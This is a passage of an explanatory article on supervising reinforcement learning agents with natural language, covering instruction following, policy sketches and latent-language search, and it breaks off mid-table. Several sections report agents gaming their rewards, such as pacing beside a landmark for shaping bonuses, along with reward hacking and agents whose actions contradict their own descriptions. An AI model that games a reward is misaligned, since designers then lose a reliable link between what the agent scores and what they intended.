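# Natural language as supervision for reinforcement learning agents: instruction following and latent language

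## How reinforcement learning works and where language can enter it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot controller, improves by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and a number called the reward measures how well things went. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Agents trained this way have beaten human champions at Go, but someone must first define the reward, and many goals that are easy to state in a sentence are hard to write as a formula. For about two decades, researchers have therefore also tried to supervise agents in ordinary language, which people can use to state the goal, outline the steps, describe good behaviour or correct mistakes. In a related group of methods, the agent produces sentences as an intermediate step and then acts on them. Such text is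 usually called latent language. Both approaches depend on words keeping their ordinary meaning when the agent uses them. This is hard to check, because an agent can do well at its task while using words in ways no person would.

### A treasure hunt

An agent plays a game on a grid where some squares hold water, a few hold landmarks such as a heart, a tree or a rock, and treasure is hidden under one square. The agent can step north, south, east or west, or it can dig. Digging ends the game and earns a reward of 1 if the treasure is under the agent, and 0 otherwise. Each game has a new map with the landmarks in different places, but the treasure is always three squares east of the heart. Nobody tells the agent this rule. The example simplifies an experiment in *Learning with Latent Language* (2017) by Andreas, Klein and Levine, in which the agent looked for the rule by trying out sentences.

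Reinforcement learning has standard names for the parts of this game. The state is the situation the agent is in: the map, the agent's own position and the place of the treasure. The agent observes all of it except the treasure. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. Textbooks write it π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. One game from start to dig is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

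G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets it as assuming that the interaction ends at the next step with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, the value Andreas and colleagues used, an agent that starts seven steps from the treasure, walks straight there and digs has a return of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. Four wasted steps would reduce the return to about 0.31. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over maps and over chance.

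### Why reward alone is weak supervision

An untrained policy acts roughly at random. With five equally likely actions, 79% of episodes end before the agent has taken seven steps, because it digs too soon. If the treasure is four squares across and three up from the start on an open grid, a random agent digs in the right place about once in 1,800 episodes. In the simplest training methods, each episode shifts the network's weights in proportion to its return, so the other 1,799 change nothing. Rewards this rare are called sparse. In the dataset that Andreas and colleagues adapted, the agent only had to reach the goal square, which random walkers did reasonably often. They deliberately made the rewards sparser by adding the dig action, which forces the agent to commit to one square.

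Even a success gives the agent little information. The first treasure is three squares east of the heart, but it may also be two squares north of a rock and in the fourth row from the top. The reward is 1 whichever explanation is right, and only more maps can separate them. Nothing in the agent's observations or actions suggests that landmarks and offsets matter. This is part of why reinforcement learning is slow. Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019) wrote in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* that reinforcement learning methods needed millions or billions of interactions and often did poorly on tasks only slightly different from those in training.

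An obvious remedy is reward shaping, which rewards the agent for progress as well as for success, but it is easy to get wrong. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. In the treasure hunt, if the designer adds 0.1 for every step that ends beside the heart, an agent that paces back and forth there forever collects a discounted return of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. From the square just east of the heart, going for the treasure takes two steps and a dig, which is worth 0.9² = 0.81. Pacing has the higher return, so better training makes the agent more likely to pace.

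A known fix is to add a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move from state s to state s′, where Φ is a score for how promising a state is. The agent then loses whatever it gained by approaching the heart when it moves away. Over an episode, the added rewards cancel to a constant that depends only on the starting state, so the best policy does not change, a result Murphy traces to a 1999 proof. But someone still has to know which states are promising, and the fix preserves any omissions in the original reward. If the designer cares about a flower bed between the agent and the treasure but the reward does not account for it, this kind of shaping will not correct the omission.

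### Four places for words

The sentence "dig three squares east of the heart" gives an agent information that it would otherwise need thousands of episodes to learn. How the sentence helps the agent depends on where it is used in the learning process.

Language can enter most directly through the policy's input. Instead of π(a|s), the network computes π(a|s,g), where the goal g is a sentence. This is called an instruction-conditioned policy. The same network should make the agent walk to the east of the heart when given one sentence and to the north of the tree when given another. In the version Andreas and colleagues built, one part of the network turns the sentence into a list of numbers and another part does the same for the map. Each action has learned weights that combine the two lists into a score, and actions with higher scores are more likely to be chosen.

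That arithmetic does not tie the word "heart" to hearts. Training has to create the link, which is called grounding, from examples in which the sentence, the map and the right behaviour vary together. If every training map held a single landmark, the policy could ignore the noun and still succeed, and the fault would show only on a map with two. Luketina and colleagues point out that a system with no outside knowledge of language cannot generalise to unfamiliar synonyms and paraphrases, so learning "fetch a stick" does not prepare it for "grab a stick and come back". Familiar words in new combinations are also difficult, and Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, still count them as an open challenge. An agent may have learned "three squares east of the heart" and "two squares north of the tree" and yet fail at "three squares east of the tree".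 They add that a more detailed instruction does not necessarily help, because what matters is whether the link from words to states and actions is precise enough to act on.

Words can also be the source of the reward. A person who hears "open the drawer" understands the task and can roughly judge progress towards it, and *GoalLadder* (2025) asks whether a program can extract a reward from the same words. One way is to measure how well a picture of the current state fits the sentence. Murphy gives the formula

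R(s,g) = φ(s)·ψ(g) / (‖φ(s)‖ ‖ψ(g)‖)

where φ(s) is a list of numbers that a pretrained model computes from the picture and ψ(g) is one that it computes from the sentence. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two, so it approaches 1 as the picture comes to fit the words. Another way is to have a language model write the reward as program code. The prompt in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) tells the model that a programmer has already specified the task reward, and asks it for an additional reward that reflects the user's preferences. In the treasure hunt that could be a penalty for stepping on flowers.

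When a reward is made from words, the words shape the policy only during training, and the policy may never receive them as input. The reward can still be wrong, because errors can arise in translating the words into numbers. *Reward-Zero* (2026) lists three risks: grounding that fails when observations and text do not match, biases from the language model, and reward hacking, where an agent scores highly without doing what its designer wanted. Models that judge pictures also make mistakes, and according to *GoalLadder* their error rate is not known in advance.

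Subtasks such as "go to the heart", "walk three squares east" and "dig" fall between the goal and the single step. In a hierarchical policy, an instructor chooses the next subtask and an executor turns it into steps. The heart is in plain view, so going to it is much easier to learn than finding hidden treasure, and an executor that can do it can reuse the skill when the treasure moves. If the instructor and executor communicate in sentences, the whole is called a latent language policy. One drawback is the extra training. Luketina and colleagues observed in 2019 that a single policy had to be trained on each instruction separately before it could follow a sequence of them. Someone also has to decide how much one sentence should cover. Tayal and colleagues give the examples "make coffee", "go to the kitchen" and "close the gripper", which each need a different connection to the motors.

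The last place language can enter is after the agent has acted. If the agent digs one square too far west, the reward is 0, the same as for digging in the far corner. A person who says "one square further east" gives both the direction and the size of the error. Tayal and colleagues stress that the effect of such a comment depends on when the agent gets it. During an episode it can redirect the agent without changing the network's weights, whereas in training it changes the weights and so all later behaviour.

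Much training also discards part of a person's comment. Methods that learn from preferences usually record only which attempt the person preferred, not why. Training on the full comment preserves the reason, but a model that has learned to follow criticism may also follow criticism that is wrong. Tayal and colleagues acknowledge that there are no formal guarantees about when verbal feedback speeds up learning or improves a policy, so the case for it rests on experiments.

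### Language the task requires and language that only helps

Luketina and colleagues proposed a distinction that applies at any of these four places. In language-conditional learning, language is part of the task, and the agent must interpret it to succeed. In language-assisted learning, the text makes learning easier, but the agent could in principle manage without it. The same sentence can play either role. If the treasure moved to a new offset in every game and only a sentence revealed where, the task would be language-conditional. If one rule held in every game, the task would be language-assisted, because the agent could learn the rule by digging and the sentence would only save it a lot of that digging. Luketina and colleagues note that the categories overlap, since step-by-step instructions are often unnecessary for solving the underlying problem but still give the policy structure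 or supply extra rewards.

The survey also separates task-specific text, such as a manual for one game, from general text, from which a model can learn facts such as that keys open locks. In 2019 most research was language-conditional and used task-specific text, with most sentences generated from templates rather than written by people. Pretrained language models have since made general text far easier to use.

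If a task requires language, an agent that misreads the text usually goes to the wrong square and loses reward. But when language only helps, the agent can misread or ignore the text and still eventually learn the task, so its success is much weaker evidence that the words mean anything to it.

### Three questions about meaning

An agent's words can match what a person would mean by them in three ways. Agreement with human descriptions means that the text a model infers matches a human annotator's description of the same task. Faithful execution means that the agent's behaviour matches the ordinary meaning of the text it was given or wrote. Match with intent means that the inferred text or reward captures what the person wanted, including what they left unsaid. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold.

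A model's description can disagree with an annotator's because the annotator is wrong. In an experiment on editing words by a hidden rule, Andreas and colleagues found that people asked to describe the rule occasionally wrote things like "I have no idea". A model that infers and applies the right rule will disagree with such an annotator, but the disagreement isn't the model's error. The same paper reports an image classifier that often answered correctly although its descriptions rarely matched the reference captions, which were generated by a grammar rather than written by people. Some of the mismatched descriptions described the same images in different words, and others were incomplete but happened to be enough to classify the images correctly. Disagreement is a reason to look closer, but it does not by itself show that the model is wrong.

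Execution can fail even when the instruction is right. Suppose the agent writes "three squares east of the heart", which is what the annotator wrote and exactly what the owner of the treasure wants, but the executor walks two squares and digs. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021) measured mismatches of this sort in a strategy game by counting how often the executor trained one type of unit after a message to build another. Semantic drift is a change during training that makes the use of words conflict with their ordinary meaning.

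In the flower bed example, only intent fails. The agent and the annotator both write "three squares east of the heart", and the agent takes the shortest route there, which runs through the flowers. The owner wanted the flowers left alone but never thought to mention it. This can happen only because descriptions leave things out. If the annotator had written down everything the owner wanted, a text that fully agreed with the annotation would also match the intent.

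An agent can earn the maximum return even when the description is wrong, the behaviour contradicts it, and the text is not what the owner wanted. This happens if, for example, an instructor always writes "three squares west of the heart" and an executor has learned to go east when it receives the word "west", and together they find the treasure on every map.

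## Instructions and task outlines as training signals, 2009–2017

Early work on supervising agents with language mostly used existing text written for people, such as help articles and game manuals. The agent had to learn from reward how to act on the text.

### Help articles and a game manual

In 2009 Branavan, Chen and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions*, trained a program to carry out Microsoft's help articles on a copy of Windows 2000. For each action, the program picked some words from the current sentence, a command such as left-click or type-into, and an object on the screen. It had about 27 options at each step. It scored each one by adding up learned weights θ for features φ(s,a), such as how closely a word matched a button's label, and turned the scores into probabilities:

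p(a|s) = exp(θ·φ(s,a)) / Σₐ′ exp(θ·φ(s,a′))

After each article, the weights moved in proportion to the reward r:

θ ← θ + r Σₜ [φ(sₜ,aₜ) − Σₐ′ p(a′|sₜ) φ(sₜ,a′)]

The bracketed term is the features of the chosen action minus the average features over all the options. If clicking the "Run..." menu item for the word "Run" led to a positive reward, label matching gained weight in later choices.

It is hard to check automatically whether the steps fixed the computer, so Branavan and colleagues used a rougher reward that didn't require anyone to mark the correct clicks. If no word in a sentence matched anything on the screen, the program had probably made a mistake earlier, and the reward was −1. Otherwise the reward was positive, rising with the share of words the program had used and falling with the number of actions.

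With this reward alone, the program correctly carried out the instructions in 15 of 40 unseen articles. It got 21 right after training on 70 articles with every correct action marked, and 19 when only 20 of the 70 were marked. A simple rule that left-clicked objects in the order the sentence named them got 4 right.

They also tested the program on Crossblock, a puzzle game in which the player clears a grid by drawing lines through groups of squares. Players had posted written solutions, which served as the text. Every puzzle has the same goal, so the task is language-assisted. The program solved 45% of the puzzles and a version without access to the text solved 34%, so the text raised the success rate by about 11 percentage points.

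Even when the program completed a task correctly, it did not always link words to the same actions as human annotators did. It matched the annotators on 82% of the words in correctly completed articles and 69% in correctly completed puzzles. Training on annotated actions raised these figures to 99% and 87%. The reward measured how many words the program used, but not whether it linked them to the right actions.

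Strategy manuals give advice that applies only in some situations, unlike help articles, which spell out each step. In *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (2011), Branavan, Silver and Barzilay used the official manual of Civilization II, a game in which players build cities and armies to take over a map. The manual's 2,083 sentences include advice to found cities on plains or grassland with a river.

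At each turn, the program played 500 short simulated games from the current position and chose the action with the best average outcome. In the simulations, it picked moves using a learned function Q(s,a,d), which predicted how well action a would turn out in state s, given the document d. To compute Q, a neural network selected the sentence most relevant to the state and action, and labelled each of its words as describing an action, a state or neither. It then combined the sentence and its labels with features of the game. For example, one feature was active when the action was to found a city, the square had a river, and the selected sentence contained "build" and "city" as action words and "river" as a state word.

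The learning signal was the ratio of the two players' game scores at the end of each simulation. The program compared this ratio with the predicted Q and used the error to correct all its weights, including those used to choose the sentence and label the words.

The program beat the game's built-in opponent within 100 turns in 53.7% of games, while a simpler player that saw only the game won 17.3%. Most of that gap does not come from reading, because the same network still won 40.3% when Branavan and colleagues shuffled the words of the manual. A fairer estimate of what the manual's sentences contributed is therefore about 13 percentage points. The individual words may also have helped, since a shuffled manual still contains "river" and "city".

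The 2011 paper also gave a win rate of 78.8% for full-length games. This was too high because a bug in the open-source copy of the game made it crash more often when the program was losing. Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2012) corrected the figure to 65.4% in a journal version with the same title. The best player that did not use text won 31.5% of its games.

They also tested the program's choice of sentences directly, by mixing the manual with an equal number of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The program picked manual sentences 72% of the time overall and 94% of the time in the first 25 turns. They attributed the decline to the manual having little advice on later play, because it is written for beginners. A program that had the text for only the first 50 turns won as often as one that had it throughout.

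Some of the grounding was built in. Luketina and colleagues point out that hand-written features matched game terms to the same words in the manual, such as the action "irrigate" to the word "irrigate". But only 135 of the game's labels appear in the manual, and the program still won 49% of games without these features, a drop that could be due to chance. The game score still seems to have been enough to link many words to the right parts of the game.

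### Policy sketches

Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017), in *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, gave their agent much less to read. A policy sketch is an ordered list of named subtasks, with no account of how to do them. The agent gets no reward for finishing a subtask and no signal that one has ended. Their main test was a crafting game in a two-dimensional world modelled on Minecraft, where the agent gathers raw materials and takes them to stations that turn them into something else. Two of the sketches are:

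- make planks: get wood, use toolshed
- make sticks: get wood, use workbench

Each name has its own subpolicy, a small neural network that takes the current state and assigns a probability to each ordinary action and to a STOP action. To make planks, the agent follows the "get wood" network until it outputs STOP, then does the same with the "use toolshed" network. To make sticks, it starts with the same "get wood" network and then switches to "use workbench". The networks do not receive the name of the task.

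This sharing gives "get wood" a meaning. If the agent trained only on planks, it would be rewarded when a plank exists, whichever network did the work, so "get wood" could complete the whole task and "use toolshed" could stop at once. When the agent also trains on sticks, a "get wood" network that continues to the toolshed brings it to the workbench with planks instead of wood. The episode then earns no reward, and training makes the detour less likely.

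Two tasks still allow a different wrong division, in which the "get wood" network stops at once and the other two networks each fetch wood themselves. The sketch for rope is "get grass, use toolshed", so a toolshed network that always fetched wood first would waste steps when making rope. That network could still learn to fetch wood only when the agent is not carrying grass, so the tasks never completely rule out the wrong division. But eight of the ten crafting tasks include "get wood", and just collecting wood is the easiest behaviour that works in all eight.

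The training method is a form of actor-critic learning, which compares each outcome with a prediction. For the subpolicy with name b, the update is

θ_b ← θ_b + α Σᵢ ∇log π_b(aᵢ|sᵢ) · (qᵢ − c_τ(sᵢ))

where α sets the size of the update and qᵢ is the return the agent actually collected from step i onwards. The critic c_τ(sᵢ) is a learned estimate of the return to expect from that state in task τ. Actions that turn out better than expected become more likely, and the rest become less likely.

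Each task has its own critic because the same behaviour can lead to different returns in different tasks. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that has just picked up wood and is ten steps from a plank can expect a return of about 0.35. If its task is instead to get a gem forty steps away, it can expect about 0.015. A critic that averaged the two would predict 0.18, so useful wood-gathering would look like a mistake whenever the task was to get the gem. When Andreas and colleagues replaced the critics with a constant, performance after three million episodes was less than half as good.

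A random agent almost never finds a reward on tasks with four or five parts, and the critics do not help an agent that never finds one. Training therefore follows a curriculum that starts with the shortest sketches and adds longer ones once the average reward on every current task reaches 0.8. It samples current tasks in proportion to 1 minus their average reward, so a task at 0.2 comes up eight times as often as one at 0.9. Getting the gem takes five subtasks, most of which the agent has already practised in other tasks before it has to get the gem.

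Andreas and colleagues also tested the method in a maze and on a cliff. The maze sketches list directions between rooms, such as "left, left, down", and some doors need keys. On the cliff, a simulated four-legged robot must learn to walk by controlling its joints while following compass directions along a winding path. In the cliff task, the agent also receives small rewards for progress.

They compared the method with separate policies for each task, a joint policy that took the whole sketch as input, and an older hierarchical method that estimates the value of each action within each subtask. A fourth comparison was option-critic, which has to discover subtasks without any sketches. Learning from sketches with subpolicies was faster and earned more reward in all three environments. In the crafting game, these were the shares of tasks completed:

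| Method | Trained on all tasks | New task with a sketch | New task without a sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subpolicy per name | 89% | 77% | 76% |
| Joint policy given the sketch | 49% | 1% | not applicable |
| Option-critic | 47% | not applicable | 42% |
| Separate policies | 44% | not applicable | 1% |

Andreas and colleagues tested the agent on two tasks left out of training, making a bed and making an axe. Given a sketch, the agent ran the subpolicies in order, with no further learning. Without a sketch, it learned by trial and error which subpolicy to run next. The crafting game has eight subtask names, so there are only 4,096 possible sketches of four subtasks, a far smaller search than one over single steps.

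The result for new sketches is weaker than it looks. The sketch for the held-out axe task is "get wood, use workbench, get iron, use toolshed". The sketch for the gem, which stayed in training, begins with the same four steps, so the agent may have practised making axes while learning to make gems. The sketch for the bed is a new combination, but Andreas and colleagues report only a combined figure for the two held-out tasks.

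### What the names contribute

The joint policy received the same sketches but completed barely half the training tasks, so providing the names as input was not enough. The gain came from assigning each name its own network and reusing that network wherever the name appeared. The names thus indicate to the learner which parts of different tasks are alike.

Training does not use the English meaning of the subtask names. It would work just as well if "get wood" were replaced with "b1" in every sketch, or swapped with "get grass" throughout. The networks for "get wood" and "get iron" have nothing in common despite the shared verb, and a new name such as "get stone" would need a new network trained from scratch. Luketina and colleagues note that using one module per description is practical only when the vocabulary is simple enough.

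The agent's success on new sketches supports the claim that the behaviour attached to a name is consistent enough to work in another task. Andreas and colleagues take this success to suggest something broader, that the subpolicies had discovered the behaviour the sketch's words describe. The behaviour matches the English because the sketch writers used "get wood" whenever the task called for wood. If they had consistently written "get grass" instead, the agent would have scored the same, but anyone reading the sketch would have expected the wrong behaviour.

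The reward also does not require the agent to follow the outline. In the maze, the agent earns its reward for reaching the right room by any route. The sketch gives one route that works, but others may exist, and some may be shorter.

Sketches also limit people to a fixed list of subtask names. By 2019 researchers were training pairs of models in which one wrote free-form instructions for the other.

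### Rewards for completing a command

In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017) rewarded an agent for completing each instruction, such as "Climb down the ladder", in the game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to cross a room full of hazards and reach a key before scoring any points. A standard learning algorithm still scored zero after 200 million frames.

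Kaplan and colleagues wrote a list of commands for the agent to complete in order. A network turned the last two frames into one list of ten numbers and the current command into another. If the dot product of the two lists was positive, the command counted as complete, and the agent received a bonus and moved on to the next command. The policy also received both lists as input.

The agent scored 3,500, when the best score on a public leaderboard was 2,500. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores were not directly comparable, because their agent in effect had a walkthrough. A method without language, which gave its agent a bonus for exploring, had reached 6,600 with more training.

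It is also unclear how much the sentences themselves helped. In an earlier trial, Kaplan and colleagues rewarded the agent just for reaching hand-picked places in the first room, and it averaged 400 points. With the sentences, it scored 500 after 10 million frames. Much of the early gain may have come from more frequent rewards.

The network judged commands almost perfectly even in a room that Kaplan and colleagues had left out of its training data, which is better evidence that it had learned something general about the commands. But its training labels came from hand-written code that located objects on the screen and listed which commands the frames satisfied, so "Climb down the ladder" meant whatever that code checked for. The code gave the words a link to English that policy sketches lacked, but each new kind of command needed a new check, and each game needed its own detectors. Kaplan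 and colleagues had already found writing detectors laborious in the simpler game Breakout, where the paddle shrinks and the ball changes colour. Later researchers instead trained reward models on people's descriptions and judgements.

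## Searching over descriptions to learn a new task (2017)

With help articles, game manuals and lists of commands, someone has to write new text for each new task. In *Learning with Latent Language*, Andreas and colleagues needed descriptions only for a set of training tasks. For a new task, the program proposed its own descriptions, tried them and kept the one that worked best. They tested the method on recognising concepts in images, editing words by a hidden rule and the treasure hunt. Only the treasure hunt involves reinforcement learning, but the other two experiments include comparisons that it lacks, and they show more clearly how the chosen text can differ from what a person would write.

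### Two models and a search

The method is meant for few-shot learning, where the learner has only a handful of examples of a new task. It first trains on many other tasks, each with its own examples and description. An interpretation model f(x; η, w) takes an input x, such as a picture, and a description w, and predicts the output y, such as whether the picture fits the description. Training looks for the weights η that make the total error as small as possible:

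η* = argmin_η Σᵢ Σⱼ L(f(xᵢⱼ; η, wᵢ), yᵢⱼ)

Here i indexes the tasks, j indexes the examples within a task, and the loss L grows as the prediction gets worse. All tasks share the same weights, so only the description distinguishes one task from another.

For a new task, the weights stay as they are and the learner looks for the description with the lowest loss on the new examples:

w* = argmin_w Σⱼ L(f(xⱼ; η*, w), yⱼ)

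The search is difficult because it covers every possible string of words. Neural networks normally learn through small adjustments to their weights, but no small adjustment turns "left" into "right". Trying every string is also impractical. The image captions use only 30 different words and average 12 words in length, but that still allows about 5 × 10¹⁷ different 12-word strings.

A second network, the proposal model q, therefore suggests candidates. It trains on the same described tasks in the opposite direction, by predicting the description from the examples:

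λ* = argmax_λ Σᵢ log q(wᵢ | xᵢ₁, yᵢ₁, …, xᵢₙ, yᵢₙ; λ)

where λ stands for its weights. On a new task, the learner draws a fixed number of descriptions from q, uses f to compute the loss of each, and keeps the one with the lowest. The probability that q gives a description affects whether it becomes a candidate, but not whether it wins. Researchers later used related methods to infer missing labels for demonstrations.

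### Why a sentence is hard to overfit

A model overfits when it relies on patterns in its examples that do not hold for new cases. If each image task had 512 adjustable numbers instead of a caption, countless settings of those numbers would fit four example pictures perfectly, and most would fail on a fifth. A caption leaves much less freedom because the image dataset has only 2,643 distinct captions, so choosing one amounts to about 11 yes-or-no decisions.

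It also matters which captions the learner tries, because many wrong ones could fit the examples by chance. If a wrong caption had an even chance of fitting each picture, one in 16 would fit all four, leaving about 165 wrong captions. Language has short phrases for distinctions that people find useful. Andreas and colleagues contrast "left of the circle" with "mean saturation of the first five pixels in the third column", which is much longer and unlikely to be what any task is about. A learner that favours short descriptions of the kind people write therefore starts from plausible guesses. Statisticians call this kind of preference, held before seeing any data, a prior.

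Searching over short computer programs has a similar advantage, but someone has to write the basic operations first. That is manageable for editing text but close to impossible for vision. Nobody can hand-write a program that recognises a small dog, as Andreas and colleagues point out, but a network can learn to recognise one from captioned photographs.

In the image experiment, the prior also has to steer the search away from descriptions that are too broad. The loss cannot penalise them, because all four example pictures fit the concept. For example, "a shape is to the right of a shape" is true of every picture in which a red ellipse is to the right of another ellipse. With a perfect interpreter, the search would avoid this caption only if the proposal model rarely suggested it.

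### Image concepts

The pictures came from ShapeWorld, a program that draws simple scenes, here with four or five coloured shapes. In each task, the learner saw four pictures that fit a concept, such as "a white ellipse is to the left of a green cross", and had to decide whether a fifth picture fit it too. Random guessing would be right half the time. A grammar generated the captions. There were 9,000 training tasks and 1,000 test tasks.

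A network pretrained on photographs turned each picture into a list of numbers, and another network did the same for the caption. The interpretation model computed the probability of a match from the dot product of the two lists. The proposal model received the average of the lists for the four example pictures, and the learner drew ten captions from this model.

Andreas and colleagues compared the search with multitask learning, which gives each task its own adjustable numbers in place of a caption, and with meta-learning, which compares the fifth picture directly with the average of the first four. They also tried a version of meta-learning that had to predict the caption during training but made no use of captions afterwards. They ran the same comparisons for string editing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

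| Method | Images, test | Images, new concepts in validation | String editing, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multitask learning | 59 | 49 | 50 |
| Meta-learning | 64 | 62 | 62 |
| Meta-learning with caption prediction | 64 | 69 | 59 |
| Search over descriptions | 70 | 72 | 76 |
| True caption supplied | 78 | 80 | not applicable |

The interpretation model got 22% of the test pictures wrong even when it was given the true caption. The error rate rose by another 8 percentage points when the caption had to be found, so the interpreter was the larger source of mistakes.

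Half of the validation tasks used concepts that did not appear in training. On these, the search scored 10 points higher than plain meta-learning but only 3 points higher than meta-learning with caption prediction. The captions may have helped mostly by improving how the network represented pictures, and writing a caption for the new task may have added little.

Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019), in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, tested this idea directly. They trained a network to classify pictures and predict captions at the same time by minimising L_class + λL_caption, where λ sets the weight of the caption loss. They then discarded the caption predictor and classified new pictures without any text. On ShapeWorld, this network scored 67.3% and the search over descriptions scored 66.6%, a difference too small to separate them. A network trained without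 captions scored 60.6%. Mu and colleagues think the 2017 version of caption prediction did worse because it used separate networks for the example pictures and the test picture, and only the network for the example pictures learned from captions.

They also tried photographs of birds, with descriptions by crowd workers. The learner saw one photo of each of five species and had to assign new photos to the right species. The network with caption prediction got 61.2% right, the one without language 58.0%, and the search over descriptions only 54.0%. The search learned from 20 descriptions per species and had to rely on generated text that sometimes got the bird's colour or beak wrong. Mu and colleagues concluded that any benefit of the search probably came from the captions' effect on the image network, and that basing the decision on a sentence could do harm.

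In another test, they shuffled the words within each training caption. This made little difference to their own method on ShapeWorld, even though shuffling removes the information about which shape is on which side. They suggest that the network could often infer the relation from the shapes that kept appearing in the examples. Captions can therefore raise accuracy even when the network doesn't use the meaning of the whole sentence.

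### String editing

In the string editing task, the learner saw five words before and after a change and had to make the same change to a sixth word. If "wafer" becomes "ilafer" and "paneling" becomes "ilaneling", then "chaser" should become "ilhaser". Andreas and colleagues generated the rules at random, applied them to dictionary words and paid crowd workers to describe them. A worker had to get the sixth word right before writing a description. The dataset has 3,000 tasks for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing. For each new task, the learner drew 100 descriptions from the proposal model and kept the one that best helped the interpretation model reproduce the five examples.

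This gave the right sixth word in 76% of test tasks, compared with 62% for meta-learning. Training to predict descriptions without using them, which had helped in the image experiment, did slightly worse here than plain meta-learning. The validation results show that the whole improvement came from trying many descriptions and checking them against the examples. Accuracy was 66% with a single description from the proposal model, the same as for meta-learning, and 80% with 100 descriptions to choose from.

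The random rules also had exact definitions as regular expressions, a formal and unambiguous notation for patterns in text. When Andreas and colleagues trained the two models on regular expressions instead of English, the search reached 76% accuracy on the validation tasks. When they replaced the learned interpreter with a program that executes regular expressions exactly, accuracy rose to 90%, 14 points higher than with the learned interpreter.

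The interpretation model also did better with the descriptions it found by search (80% correct) than with those the annotators had written for the task (75%). Andreas and colleagues take this to suggest that the model generalises from the concepts better than the annotators did. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the annotators had already produced the correct sixth word and so understood the examples at least that far. Some of them, including one whose entire description was "e", wrote the rule down badly.

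The comparison was also uneven. The program had chosen its text from 100 candidates because the interpreter did well with it on the five examples, but nobody had tested the workers' text this way. A sensible description with unfamiliar wording or a spelling mistake could fail with this interpreter and still be clear to a person. The 75% measures how well the network used the workers' descriptions, and a person reading them might have done better or worse.

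When the supplied description was correct by construction, it did better than the inferred one. True regular expressions gave 88%, compared with 76% for inferred ones, and true image captions gave 78%, compared with 70%. Poor annotations are therefore probably a large part of why inferred descriptions did better than supplied ones in English.

### Treasure hunting

In the treasure hunt, the interpretation model is a policy, f(a|x; w), that takes the description w as its instruction. It trained on 250 tasks, each with a human description of where the treasure was and an expert policy that went there. Training used DAgger, an imitation method in which the agent gradually takes over control from the expert but keeps learning to copy the expert's choices. In training round t, episodes followed the expert with probability 0.95ᵗ, which drops below half by round 14. This also taught the agent what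 to do in places it would reach only through its own mistakes.

The test used 50 other tasks, with no descriptions and no expert. The agent starts each task with no examples to give the proposal model, so the model generates descriptions like those in the training data, such as "reach cell below circle". The agent draws 100 of them, follows each for ten episodes, and keeps the one with the highest average reward. It then adjusts the policy's weights with ordinary reinforcement learning, keeping the chosen description as the policy's input.

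Trying out descriptions is efficient because each one leads to purposeful behaviour. If the proposals were spread evenly over 50 possible rules, 100 of them would include the right rule 87% of the time. By contrast, a random agent that digs in the right place once in 1,800 episodes would more often than not fail in all of 1,000 episodes.

Ten episodes are usually enough to tell the right square from a wrong one, but too few to compare phrasings reliably. If one phrasing leads the agent to the treasure in 80% of episodes and a paraphrase does so in 70%, the paraphrase will do at least as well over ten episodes about 40% of the time.

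Andreas and colleagues report learning curves for this experiment, with a maximum possible reward of 3. They compared their agent with a multitask policy that used learned numbers in place of text, and with an agent that learned each task from scratch. Reward stayed low while their agent was trying out descriptions. Once it had picked one, reward rose quickly and was immediately higher than the multitask policy's. It was still below the maximum, which they attribute to the interpretation model overfitting to its training maps. Reward rose again when they trained the chosen policy further.

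Neither of these alternatives began by trying out 100 ready-made behaviours, so the experiment does not separate the value of language from the value of searching. The multitask policy had learned a list of numbers for each of the 250 training tasks, and an agent could have tried out those lists in the same way and kept the best, without any language. This might have worked quite well, since some of the rules recurred in the test tasks. Sentences have the advantage of being able to combine a familiar landmark with a familiar direction in a new way, but the paper has no separate results for such combinations.

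The last training step, fine-tuning, can also make the agent's behaviour stop matching its description. The agent works on one task with one fixed description, and the reward depends only on where it digs. If the chosen description was "reach square left of triangle" and the treasure was above the triangle, fine-tuning could still teach the agent to go above the triangle. A higher reward after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that the description was right.

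### Whether the descriptions agree with people's

Andreas and colleagues write in the introduction to the 2017 paper that the inferred descriptions "often agree with human annotations when they are correct", but in the section on images they write that the descriptions "rarely match the ground truth". Andreas (2018) kept both statements in *Learning from Language*, a doctoral dissertation that includes the same work. The statements don't strictly contradict each other, because the image captions were generated by a grammar rather than written by human annotators. However, Andreas and colleagues scored only the answers in the paper. They gave examples of how the descriptions compared but did not measure how often they agreed.

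The appendices contain six image tasks, nine string tasks and six treasure hunts, which Andreas and colleagues state they did not cherry-pick. These examples are too few to estimate how often the text and the answer agree, but they show several ways the two can differ.

The inferred descriptions look best on the treasure hunts, where all six are close paraphrases of the human ones. The program produced "go to the spade" where the annotator wrote "reach spade", and "reach the star cell" where the annotator wrote "move to the star". These are simple rules, in which the target is either the landmark or a square next to it.

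In the image examples, four of the six answers are correct, but only one of those four comes with a caption equivalent to the true one. That caption is "a green cross is to the right of a white ellipse", while the true caption puts the ellipse to the left of the cross. Another is less specific than the true caption because it omits the colour of a pentagon. The other two describe something else. For the concept "a green pentagon is to the right of a yellow shape", the program generated "a green shape is to the right of a red semicircle" and still correctly rejected the test picture, possibly by chance, since there were only two possible answers.

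Lucky guesses are much less likely in string editing, where the program has to produce a whole word. It got seven of the nine examples right. In four of the nine, however, its output differs from what the description literally says. (The dataset puts spaces between the letters to be inserted.)

| Inferred description | Test word | Literal result | Program's output | Correct output |
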